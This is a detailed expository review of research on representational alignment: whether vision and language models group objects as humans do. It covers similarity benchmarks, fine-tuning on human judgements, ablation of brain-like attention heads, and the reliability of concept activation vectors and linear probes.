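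Mehta and Bonner trained networks on a few broad classes. Their results are consistent with this, since they changed only the labels used in training. They fitted nothing to human data. A network trained on eight classes and 10,000 pictures, about 1% of ImageNet, matched human judgements better than one trained on all of ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. Mehta and Bonner derived their main set of classes from another network, CLIP, which might have passed on its own structure. But eight classes made by hand from three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) also beat the 1,000 classes, though by less.

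The composition of THINGS probably contributes to this result. Mehta and Bonner count 205 living things among the 1,854 objects, so only about one random triplet in 750 consists entirely of living things. Participants therefore seldom had to decide whether a zebra is closer to a horse or a donkey. Mehta and Bonner also report that the eight-class network did better for 82% of individual objects. But that score compares each object with all the others, so it also depends mostly on broad distinctions.

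In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open language models on 128 THINGS objects. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two items was more similar to a third. They used the answers to build a 30-dimensional space for each model, then measured how well it matched the human one after rotation and scaling. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of alignment. Larger models did better when size was considered alone, but the number of parameters was not a significant predictor after accounting for other features. Models also trained on images did slightly worse than comparable text-only models, although the sample contained few image-trained models.

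High scores on other tests did not guarantee alignment. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on a demanding reasoning benchmark, but several open models that scored much lower matched people's similarity judgements better. FastText, an old and simple method that gives each word one fixed vector, also did notably well.

These findings are correlations across existing models, which differ in many ways. Studdiford and colleagues also inferred each model's space from its answers rather than from its activation vectors. An instruction-tuned model may simply be better at answering the question, which would make its answers less noisy even if its latent space were no more human-like.

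Models can also give answers similar to people's but differ in which items they place close together. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or sentimental each sentence was. The average ratings for each type of sentence agreed fairly well, especially for GPT-4. Agreement was generally weaker on which sentences lay close together, particularly for idioms and slang. Size made little difference among three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters.

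Models that take both pictures and text can apparently come very close to human perception in a narrow domain. Sanders and colleagues had such models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of rocks and built a space from each model's ratings. They used these spaces to predict how people had sorted 120 rocks into 10 geological categories. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted the sorting better than a space built from human ratings did. However, the human ratings were sparse and therefore noisy, while the models rated every pair and GPT-4o's rating was an average over its likely answers, so the result doesn't mean that the models perceive rocks in a more human way than people do.

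Embedding models, which search engines and recommendation systems use to turn words or pictures into vectors, match human judgements less well. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, showed 115 people two pairs of items at a time and asked which pair was more alike. Seven text models agreed with people on 57 to 69% of the comparisons, and five models that handle both text and pictures agreed on 52 to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. The text models were tested only on words, while the mixed models were also tested on pictures. But the mixed models did worst on words, so the pictures don't explain their lower scores.

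People hardly agreed with one another in this benchmark either, scoring 0.06 to 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues formed the pairs at random, so many comparisons presumably had no obvious answer. They give no noise ceiling, but their data allow a rough estimate. On the 75 comparisons with at least 11 answers, the average variance was 0.20, which corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28. Always giving the majority's answer would therefore match at most about 72% of individual answers on those comparisons.

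### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

With a fully flexible linear map, several vision models now come close to the noise ceiling on THINGS, and none is significantly better than all the others. Avitan and Golan tested whether the ranking from such a comparison means anything. With human data nobody knows the right answer, so they created data for which they did. They took 20 vision models and proceeded as follows:

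1. Fit a linear map for each model to 4.5 million human choices.
2. Set each model's temperature so that its answers vary as much as people's do, which means a noise ceiling of 67.8%.
3. Pick one fitted model as the source and let it answer new random triplets, drawing each answer from its probabilities.
4. Give these answers to all 20 models, including the original version of the source, and fit a new map for each from scratch.
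5. Test every model on answers about pictures that it did not see during fitting, and check whether the source comes first.

They repeated this 600 times for each of 18 sample sizes, using each model as the source 30 times. Guessing would identify the source in 5% of cases. With a few thousand triplets, the procedure succeeded less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, which is typical of smaller experiments, it succeeded less than half the time. The success rate levelled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million triplets.

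Avitan and Golan reduced every model to its 500 main directions, so that all the maps were the same size, but the results did not improve, so unequal numbers of weights do not explain the failure. With 30 candidates, the winner had the same kind of training (with labels, without labels, or with captions) as the model that produced the data 73.7% of the time, so the errors were not just confusions between near-identical models. The errors were also biased towards certain models. One version of CLIP often won on data that other models had produced, while four of the 20 models had an average rank worse than second on their own data.

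A model can lose on answers it generated itself if the linear map has to change it more than a rival. Step 1 pulls all 20 models towards the same human geometry, so their synthetic answers resemble one another. In step 4, each model starts again from its original form. One that started far from the human geometry has to relearn a large change from noisy answers, while a rival that started close needs only a small correction, which it can learn more accurately from the same data. Avitan and Golan's regression supports this account. The source model was harder to identify if fitting had changed it a lot, and easier to tell apart from a rival that fitting had changed a lot. It was also harder to identify if its fitted space spread its variance over many dimensions.

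The obvious remedy is to reduce the fitting. Avitan and Golan repeated the experiment with no fitting, with a map that could only stretch or shrink existing dimensions, and with a map limited to 10 output dimensions. The more flexible the map was, the better the models predicted people's judgements and the harder it was to identify the source.

Without fitting, the average accuracy on human choices drops markedly. An unfitted score also penalises a network that makes the right distinctions but weights them differently from people, like the one that gave colour too much weight. Even a network that processed pictures much as people do would probably not match their emphasis exactly. Someone who only wants to predict human choices should therefore use fitting, but someone who wants to know which of two latent spaces is more human-like should rely mainly on the unfitted score. If the fitted and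 unfitted rankings disagree, a higher fitted score is weak evidence that one space is more human-like.

The 80% figure applies to these 20 models and this task. With 10 more models, success levelled off near 70%. Comparisons with real human data are harder in one respect, because the brain that produced the answers is not among the candidates. A procedure that fails to identify the true source among the candidates is hard to trust to find the closest substitute when the source is missing. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing triplets on which the candidate models disagree. A random triplet such as a cat, a dog and a car is of little use, since nearly every model gives the same answer.

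### Similarity depends on context

An older objection applies to all of these methods. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity is too flexible to have a single definition. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued against treating it as distance in a space, because people's judgements change with context and can be asymmetric, so that A seems more like B than B seems like A. But a fixed latent space gives each pair one similarity value that is the same in both directions.

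In the odd-one-out task, the third item sets a context for comparing the other two. Hebart and colleagues combine choices made with many different third items, so their similarity measure is an average over the contexts in the collection, and changing the collection changes it. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the same kind of task to 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, including "repetitive".

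Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, model context explicitly. One of their examples has a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model with fixed similarities puts the cart with the canoe, since both are vehicles, and rejects the dog. When people had a picture of a deer as context, the canoe was the odd one out, because the dog and the horse are animals. Born and colleagues compute the similarity of pictures i and j in context c as

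s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the adjusted activation vectors, and a small network computes the table A_c from the context picture. The deer can thus increase the weight of directions related to animals and reduce the weight of those related to vehicles.

Accounting for context raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points for each of six networks, compared with a fitted model that ignored context. For DINOv2, accuracy rose from 59% to 66%. Three of the six networks had already received extra training on human similarity judgements, using the method from *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, and context helped them about as much as it helped the other three.

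The result shows that a latent space can support similarities that change with context, which answers part of Tversky's objection. But it may overstate how much context matters in an ordinary odd-one-out task. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to the central one. Born and colleagues turned each trial into triplets by combining the two chosen pictures with one that the person had passed over, and used the central picture as the context. A model that ignores this context therefore lacks the picture that people were comparing the others with. Nobody had judged whether the two chosen pictures were similar to each other. The method also keeps similarity symmetric, so it doesn't address Tversky's point about asymmetry.

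### Whose judgements the data represent

The 12,340 people who gave the THINGS similarity judgements worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports 6,619 women and 4,400 men, with a mean age of 37 among those who gave their age. The objects come from a list of concepts in American English. Other studies draw on narrower groups. Bollepally and colleagues' raters were 211 undergraduates with a mean age of 19, which surely matters for a study that includes Gen Z slang. Li and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media.

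Averaging over such a group also hides differences within it. Hebart and colleagues could predict a person's second answer to the same triplet from their first 86.3% of the time, compared with about 68% between people. The repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets, so memory may have inflated the first figure. Still, the gap suggests that much of what counts as noise in the noise ceiling is stable disagreement between individuals, so a model that matched one person perfectly could get a mediocre score against the group.

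Agreement with a broad human average also does not show that a model has found the only sensible way to organise the world. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out that all the available data arise under human conditions on Earth. A network trained on photographs people chose to take and captions people wrote may pick up human categories from those choices.

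For a model with a specific use, the relevant judges are the people who will rely on it. If pathologists will use a network to sort tissue samples, its agreement with online workers about everyday objects and animals is weak evidence that it groups the samples as a pathologist would. The evaluator would do better to collect pathologists' judgements on a few thousand triplets of tissue images. All of the pathologists should judge some of the same triplets so that the evaluator can estimate the noise ceiling, since experts also disagree with one another.

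## Checking what a high alignment score predicts about behaviour

A network that groups photographs as people do might also make fewer mistakes, or learn new categories from fewer examples. To test this, some researchers compare many trained models and check whether those with higher alignment scores behave better. Others raise or lower the alignment of a single model and measure how its behaviour changes. Comparing trained models is easier, but high-scoring models may also have better training data or a more suitable architecture, and either could explain their better behaviour.

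### Alignment and performance across 491 vision models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, begin with a mathematical argument. A person teaches a network about a new object by answering questions of the form "is it closer to A than to B?", and the network interprets the answers in its own latent space. If that space disagrees with the person's on a share ε of such triplets, the same share of answers will mislead the network, as if they had come over a noisy telephone line. Information theory gives the useful part of each answer as

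C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

The network then needs at least 1/C times as many answers as one that agrees with the person perfectly. This factor is 1.9 at 90% agreement, 5.3 at 75% and 34 at 60%. The answers are useless at 50% but become useful again below that, because a network that disagrees on 90% of triplets could reverse every answer and do as well as one that agrees on 90%. The argument therefore predicts a U-shaped relation between alignment and performance at few-shot learning (learning a category from a handful of labelled examples).

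Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether alignment with humans predicts how well a model learns new categories, using 491 vision models trained on ImageNet and over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The most aligned models learned best, whether they had 1 example per category or 80. The least aligned models came second, and models with intermediate alignment did worst.

The same order appeared on three sets of difficult pictures. ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs that most networks misclassify, ImageNet-R of paintings, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch of black-and-white sketches. The table gives the average accuracy of five models at each level of alignment:

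| Test | Highest alignment | Closest to average | Lowest alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These gaps depend on how alignment is measured. The table ranks models by how well their similarities correlate with people's. When models are ranked instead by triplet agreement, the measure used in the theory, the ImageNet-A figures are 44.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%. Across all 491 models, the relation is much weaker than the extremes suggest. A model's distance from the average alignment score, in either direction, predicted about 20% of the variance in one-shot accuracy (accuracy after one example per category). For the three difficult sets, the correlations of 0.11 to 0.24 correspond to 1 to 6% of the variance.

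The good results of the least aligned models are also doubtful support for the theory. In the theory, the bottom of the U is at 50% triplet agreement, but in the experiment it is at the average score of the 491 models, and there is no reason the two should coincide. Models of the same family also cluster together. All the BEiT models had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so the left side of the U may partly reflect how that family was built.

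The relation between alignment and few-shot learning was strongest for everyday objects, like those in the similarity judgements. It was weaker for greyscale pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits.

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) trained 37 multimodal models that differed only in the component that processes pictures. They measured how closely the nearest neighbours in this component's latent space matched those in the language model's, so their score measures alignment between two networks rather than alignment with people. Models with better-matched components did better on four tests where such models often fail, including counting the legs of altered animals. The correlation was close to zero on two tests of visual reasoning, which makes it less likely that the better-matched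 components were better at everything. But the components were trained differently, and Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that repairing the mismatch would reduce the failures.

### Fine-tuning a network on human judgements

To learn whether alignment itself helps, researchers have to change it. The largest such experiment on vision models is AligNet, which *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes. The THINGS choices cover relatively few pictures, so the method uses them to train a teacher network, which then labels many more triplets:

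1. Take a large network trained on captioned pictures and fit a linear map from its latent space to the THINGS choices. The target for each triplet is the estimated probability that people choose each option, so the map also learns where people disagree. A penalty keeps the map close to a plain rescaling, which helps to preserve each picture's nearest neighbours.
2. Pass the 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures through this teacher and sort them into 500 clusters.
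3. Draw 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
4. Convert the teacher's similarities for each triplet into three probabilities with a softmax.
5. Fine-tune another network, the student, until its own probabilities come close to the teacher's.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* gives the quantity that the last step minimises. In simplified notation it is

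average over triplets of Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the three possible pairs, θ is the student's current weights and θ₀ its original ones. The first term is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. If the teacher gives cat and dog a probability of 0.8 and the other two pairs 0.1 each, while the student gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the term is 0.33. The second term discourages the student from discarding what it had already learned.

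The teacher predicted 61.7% of held-out human choices, a few points below the noise ceiling. Every student became more human-like, particularly on broad distinctions. A group of 473 people judged a new set of triplets, some made up of very different things. On those, the original networks agreed with the majority 36 to 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned networks 66 to 69%. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. One network had placed lizards near plants and fruits of similar colour or texture, and fine-tuning moved them towards other animals.

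The fine-tuned networks also did better on tests that did not involve similarity judgements. Linear probes trained on their latent spaces with one labelled example per category became more accurate in 32 of 40 comparisons, and in one, accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The fine-tuned networks also improved on four tests in which the training and test pictures show different subgroups of the same category.

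Each network is compared with its earlier version, so neither its architecture nor its original training can explain the gains. But the students learned from a large teacher as well as from people, so some of the improvement may come from what the teacher had learned about images. When AligNet and an unaligned version differed on similarity, every participant agreed with AligNet more often. The human judgements therefore changed what the student learned about similarity, but this comparison does not show how much of the accuracy gain they produced.

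Other measurements support the conclusion that the latent space itself changed. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet models with their originals and found that average accuracy on human odd-one-out choices rose from 48.0% to 57.9%. The AligNet models also predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, better than the originals did, with the average correlation rising from 0.35 to 0.40.

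*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that alignment helps networks retrieve similar pictures but may hurt classification, and that the effect depends on whether the training targets coarse or fine distinctions. This is plausible, since moving the representations of all animals closer together could make it harder to tell two species apart.

### Training multimodal models on human dimensions

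AligNet teaches a network which pictures belong together. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models the reasons as well, using the 66 dimensions fitted to the THINGS choices. For each triplet, they removed one dimension at a time to find the one whose removal most changed the predicted human choice. For a cat, a dog and a car, this would probably be a dimension related to animals. A language model then wrote a short rationale based on that dimension, and the researchers trained multimodal models to produce the rationale followed by the choice.

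Accuracy on 453,642 held-out triplets rose from 53.4% to 56.8% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 55.4% to 56.2% for one with 30 billion. The lower figures are for the original models reasoning step by step. At all three model sizes, scores rose by 3 to 4 points on MMMU, a test of expert-level questions about pictures, but fell by 0.05 to 3.6 points on MMBench, a broader test of picture understanding.

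The gain on MMMU is weak evidence that human dimensions improve reasoning. About three quarters of the 308,000 training examples were ordinary picture tasks, such as captioning and spotting differences, which E and colleagues added to preserve general skills. Since the comparison is with the original models, those examples could have produced the gain.

The rationales may also be unfaithful, because a model can learn to write them without basing its choice on the dimension they name. Naming the dimension in the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 53.4% to 49.0%. E and colleagues conclude that models have to learn the dimensions in training, but the result also shows that mentioning the right concept does not ensure that a model uses it well.

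### Making language models less brain-like

If alignment is useful, removing it should make a model perform worse. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested this on three small language models, using brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme. They trained an extra component to predict the scans from a model's activation vectors, and at the same time adjusted the model to make this component fail. A second training objective preserved the model's ability to predict words. They trained control models in the same way, but shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the text.

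The models that had lost their resemblance to the brain did worse than the controls across more than 200 language tests. The difference was significant for BERT and a Llama model, but just missed significance for GPT-2 on one set of scans. On the other set, where the procedure had removed less of the resemblance, GPT-2's results were inconsistent. When Merlin and Toneva instead trained models to predict the scans better, these models did better than the controls in every setting, but they didn't always do better than the original models.

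The shuffled control strengthens this design by ruling out damage from the fine-tuning procedure itself. But brain activity during reading depends on the words and grammar of the text, so a procedure that removes everything useful for predicting the scans will also remove information about language. The harm may come from losing that information, whether or not the model organised it as the brain does. The language tests also rely on linear probes and similar classifiers, so they measure only what information can be decoded from a model.

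### Removing the parts that resemble people

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) asked whether, if some of a language model's attention heads resemble human brain activity during a task, the model needs those heads to do that task. An attention head is a small component that gathers information from other positions in the text, and a large model has thousands of them.

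The task was to continue a pattern of words or symbols. For example, the correct continuation of AAABAAA is B. People had done a version with icons while researchers recorded their eye movements and the electrical activity at the front of the scalp. Pinier and colleagues used these recordings to build a dissimilarity matrix for eight patterns, then scored each attention head by how well its matrix correlated with the human one. They also gave each head a causal score by inserting its output from an intact prompt into the model's run on a scrambled prompt and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose.

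The two scores were almost unrelated. In 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the scores across a model's heads averaged 0.02 and never exceeded 0.08. Pinier and colleagues then switched heads off in order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off the same number of random heads. They did the same with a third score, which measures how consistently a head represents the abstract pattern across languages and question formats.

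| Order in which heads were removed | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Causal score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Consistent representation of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Resemblance to brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The causal ranking had an advantage because it selects heads for their effect on this task. Removing random heads is a fairer comparison for the brain-like heads. In 15 of the 17 models, removing the brain-like heads hurt performance more than removing random ones, so they do contribute, though much less than their resemblance to the brain might suggest.

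Some heads whose attention closely resembled people's contributed even less. These "novelty heads" attend to the symbol that appears only once, and in every model their attention correlated with where people looked. Yet removing them was never more than 0.3 points worse than removing random heads, and was usually less harmful. In five of the eight patterns the unique symbol is also the answer, so it is unclear whether people look at it because it is unusual or because they have solved the puzzle.

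These results come from one kind of brain signal, averaged over a group, and a matrix with only 28 pairs. Other recordings might point to different heads. Switching off a head can also understate its role if other heads do the same work.

### Heads that represent a concept and heads that produce the answer

Resemblance to a target can be separated from function even when the target is not human data. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) used RSA to find the attention heads that best matched an ideal table, in which two prompts count as similar only if they involve the same concept, such as "antonym". The prompts were open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Separately, the researchers identified the heads with the largest causal effect on the answer.

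In each of four language models, the two rankings shared none of their top five heads. Among the top 20, they shared 0, 1, 1 and 4 heads. The two groups were in similar layers, so comparing whole layers would have hidden the difference.

Opiełka and colleagues then added up the outputs of each group. The heads chosen by causal effect gave a "function vector", and those chosen by similarity gave a "concept vector". To compare them, they wrote prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French. For "salty", one model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" only 2%. They then added a vector for "antonym" to the model's activations. The table shows which continuation gained the most probability, in percentage points:

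| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English open questions | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French open questions | Part of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector had the larger effect when the formats matched, but it also encoded the format. The concept vector worked more consistently across formats, so its heads do affect the output, even though the causal ranking did not identify them. But adding the concept vector had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of antonyms. It seems to strengthen a concept that is already active, while the function vector can start the task by itself.

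### How both sets of findings can be true

Fine-tuning towards human judgements can improve a model even if its most human-like parts contribute little to its answers, because the experiments measure different things. AligNet changes the whole latent space and then trains a new classifier, which has to use the geometry of that space. If fine-tuning moves zebras closer to each other and further from striped blankets, one labelled zebra will be more useful for classifying the rest. Switching off heads leaves the rest of the model unchanged and tests which parts its existing computation depends on.

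Redundancy helps reconcile the two brain studies. Merlin and Toneva tried to remove brain-related information from a model's final representation, wherever it came from, while Pinier and colleagues removed particular heads, so the information could survive elsewhere. In one model, switching off 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the outputs of later heads. Pinier and colleagues also say their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Merlin and Toneva's.

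A more direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could fine-tune a network on human judgements, find the directions in its latent space that changed most, and reverse those changes one at a time. If this removed both the human-like structure and the gains on ImageNet-A, but reversing equally large changes in other directions did not remove the gains, that would be good evidence that the structure caused them.

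## Finding a human concept as a direction in latent space

A similarity score compares whole spaces, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether a network represents a particular concept, such as stripes. To look for a concept, researchers usually collect examples with and without it, then find the direction in latent space that leads from the activation vectors of the examples without it to those of the examples with it. They call this direction a concept activation vector, or CAV. The computation always produces a direction, even if the network doesn't represent the concept, so most of the work is checking what the direction represents.

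### How to build a CAV

Kim and colleagues, who introduced CAVs, define a concept by a set of examples. A user can therefore ask about any property they can find pictures of, and in some of the original experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. For "striped", the steps are:

1. Choose a layer. Colours and edges tend to appear in early layers, and more abstract concepts in later ones.
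2. Collect pictures of striped things and a comparison set without stripes, usually random pictures.
3. Run both sets through the network and record the activation vectors.
4. Train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. Training looks for weights v and a constant b such that v·a + b is positive when the activation vector a comes from a striped picture, and negative otherwise.
5. Take v as the CAV. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points to the striped side.
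6. Measure the probe's accuracy on new pictures.

The last step is essential. A layer can hold 100,000 numbers per picture, so a linear probe trained on only 100 pictures can nearly always separate them, whatever their labels.

A simpler method skips the probe and sets v to the mean activation vector of the striped pictures minus the mean of the others. The two methods can give different directions. Suppose stripes add (1, 0) to an activation vector, while something unrelated, such as the lighting, moves it back and forth along the diagonal (1, 1). With enough pictures, the difference of means is (1, 0), the same vector the stripes add. A classifier does better with (1, −1), because lighting then doesn't affect its score, but this direction is 45 degrees away from the one the stripes add.

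In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in real networks. They added artificial concepts to pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin, and compared each picture with and without the concept to find the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on three sets of pictures, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, while the classifier separated the pictures better. The classifier is therefore better for detecting a concept, and the difference of means is better for adding it to an activation vector or removing it.

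A CAV also applies only to its own layer. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) detected the concept "striped" with over 96% accuracy in every layer they tested of a standard image network. But they could not find vectors in two different layers that had the same effect on the network, even when they optimised the second vector to reproduce the effect of the first. They suspect that different layers represent different aspects of the concept.

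### The assumption that concepts are directions

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in latent space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the term.

An accurate probe is weaker evidence for this hypothesis than it seems. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a linear classifier can separate the values of a concept even if the concept has no consistent direction. For example, stripes might move the activation vectors of horses in one direction and those of shirts in another. One boundary could still separate striped from plain pictures, but adding any single vector to the activations would not turn both a plain horse and a plain shirt into striped ones.

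Some concepts may not be linearly separable. In a two-dimensional latent space, for example, zebras might lie at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), horses at (1, −1) and lions at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three, so the network can classify them perfectly. But no straight line has both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other. Because of this possibility, *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) argues for representing a concept as a region, which can have a curved boundary or consist of several parts.

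Concepts with many values may need a shape other than a single direction. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes them as curves, loops or sheets, so a circular concept such as hue would form a loop. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) shows that age, temperature, days and colours form smooth structures rather than isolated directions in one layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

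According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even if the representation contains no information about the concept. A direction is therefore a sensible first attempt for a yes-or-no property such as "striped", but a doubtful choice for age or hue.

### How the comparison set changes the direction

A CAV depends on the comparison pictures as much as on the examples of the concept. Suppose the mean activation vector of the striped pictures is (2, 3). If the mean of the comparison pictures is (1, 1), the difference is (1, 2). With another comparison set, whose mean is (2, 1), the difference is (0, 2). The cosine between these directions is 4/(2√5) ≈ 0.89, so they are about 27 degrees apart, even though the network and the striped pictures are the same.

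Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the CAV as a random quantity that depends on which pictures the evaluator happens to draw. For the difference of means, they show that

average CAV = μ₁ − μ₀, and covariance = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀,

where μ₁, Σ₁ and n₁ are the mean, the covariance (the spread) and the number of activation vectors with the concept, and μ₀, Σ₀ and n₀ are the same quantities for the comparison set. They also show that the method in *FastCAV* always gives the same direction as the difference of means. With equally large sets, so does ridge regression, a common kind of linear classifier, if the penalty on its weights is strong enough.

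Using more random comparison examples makes a CAV more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the concept examples fixed and varied the number of random examples, N, from 10 to 300. The variance of the CAV fell roughly as 1/N for image, tabular and text data, and for models that combine images with text. In their comparison on tabular data, the difference of means gave the most stable direction for a given amount of computing time.

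But this stability doesn't make the choice of comparison set less arbitrary. In the example above, suppose the comparison vectors have a variance of 1 along each axis. Random sampling typically shifts the direction (1, 2) by about 8 degrees with 10 comparison pictures, and by less than 1 degree with 1,000. Adding pictures makes the estimate of each set's direction more precise, but the 27-degree angle between the two sets' directions remains.

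Nicolson and colleagues ran into this problem with a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They wanted CAVs for features that doctors look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random skin pictures as the comparison set, the probes were only 50 to 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75% when they used comparison pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. But with these pictures, the CAVs for opposite features were often the most similar to each other. The CAV for "regular vessels" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for "irregular vessels" and a zero or negative similarity with every other concept's CAV.

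Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the two concepts shared a comparison set. If both concepts are compared with pictures without visible vessels, both directions partly represent the presence of vessels. Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs suit such cases better because they compare one concept with another. Training a probe to distinguish regular from irregular vessels should cancel what the two concepts have in common.

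### Probes that never saw the concept

High accuracy on new pictures does not show that a probe has found the intended concept. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke tested this with ResNet50, a widely used image network, and 148 kinds of object. For "horse", the procedure was as follows:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
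3. Train a second probe to tell these false positives from other pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same new pictures, 100 with horses and 100 without.

The second probe's training data contained no horses. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two kinds of probe also gave similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", different objects that often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44.

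Accuracy is misleading here because the test pictures have the same regularities as the training pictures. Most of the horses in them stand in pastures, so a probe that detects pastures will label most of the test pictures correctly. An evaluator who saw only the 74% accuracy would probably conclude that the probe had found the concept "horse".

The similarity of 0.62 is harder to interpret. The false positives are pictures that scored high on the first probe, so a second probe trained to pick them out will resemble the first, whatever the first one detects. If the first probe had found a good direction for "horse", and cows and donkeys also scored fairly high on it, the second probe could recover part of that direction from them. The experiment therefore shows that we cannot use accuracy to distinguish a concept from whatever accompanies it, but it does not show how much of an ordinary probe's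 accuracy comes from what accompanies the concept.

A more direct test is to keep the object and replace the background with a random picture that does not contain the concept. In this test, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Some of this drop may be because the edited pictures look unnatural, but the result suggests that ordinary probes rely heavily on the background.

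### How much the remedies help

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried two main ways to make probes focus on the object. The first uses outlines of the objects. A probe's score is a sum of contributions from different positions in the picture, so training can encourage high contributions inside the outline and low ones outside. The second, pooling, uses the same weights at every position, so the probe can't learn that a concept tends to appear in one part of the picture. They also made a mixed probe by averaging the ordinary and outline-trained directions.

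They measured the share of the positive contributions that fell inside the object's outline, as well as accuracy before and after replacing the background:

| Probe | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy with backgrounds replaced | Share of evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23% |
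| Ordinary classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 19% |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 21% |
| Trained on outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 23% |

The best remedy raised accuracy on the difficult pictures by less than 6 percentage points, and more than three quarters of its evidence still came from outside the object. It also did much worse on ordinary pictures. The pooled mixed probe seems the best compromise, but outlines exist only for concepts that occupy a definite area, which rules out concepts such as "greyscale".

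More training examples helped the ordinary and outline-trained probes, but not the difference of means. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show a pasture, the pasture remains part of the average, while a classifier can learn from the exception. This limits the advantage that Pahde and colleagues found, because the difference of means ignores variation unrelated to the concept but keeps everything that usually appears with it.

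Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also suggest training with harder comparison examples, such as empty pastures for "horse". Another idea is to remove from an ordinary CAV the part it shares with the CAV trained on false positives. For "car", this made roads and vegetation much less prominent in pictures generated to match the direction. But if the false positives share real features with the concept, it would remove those too.

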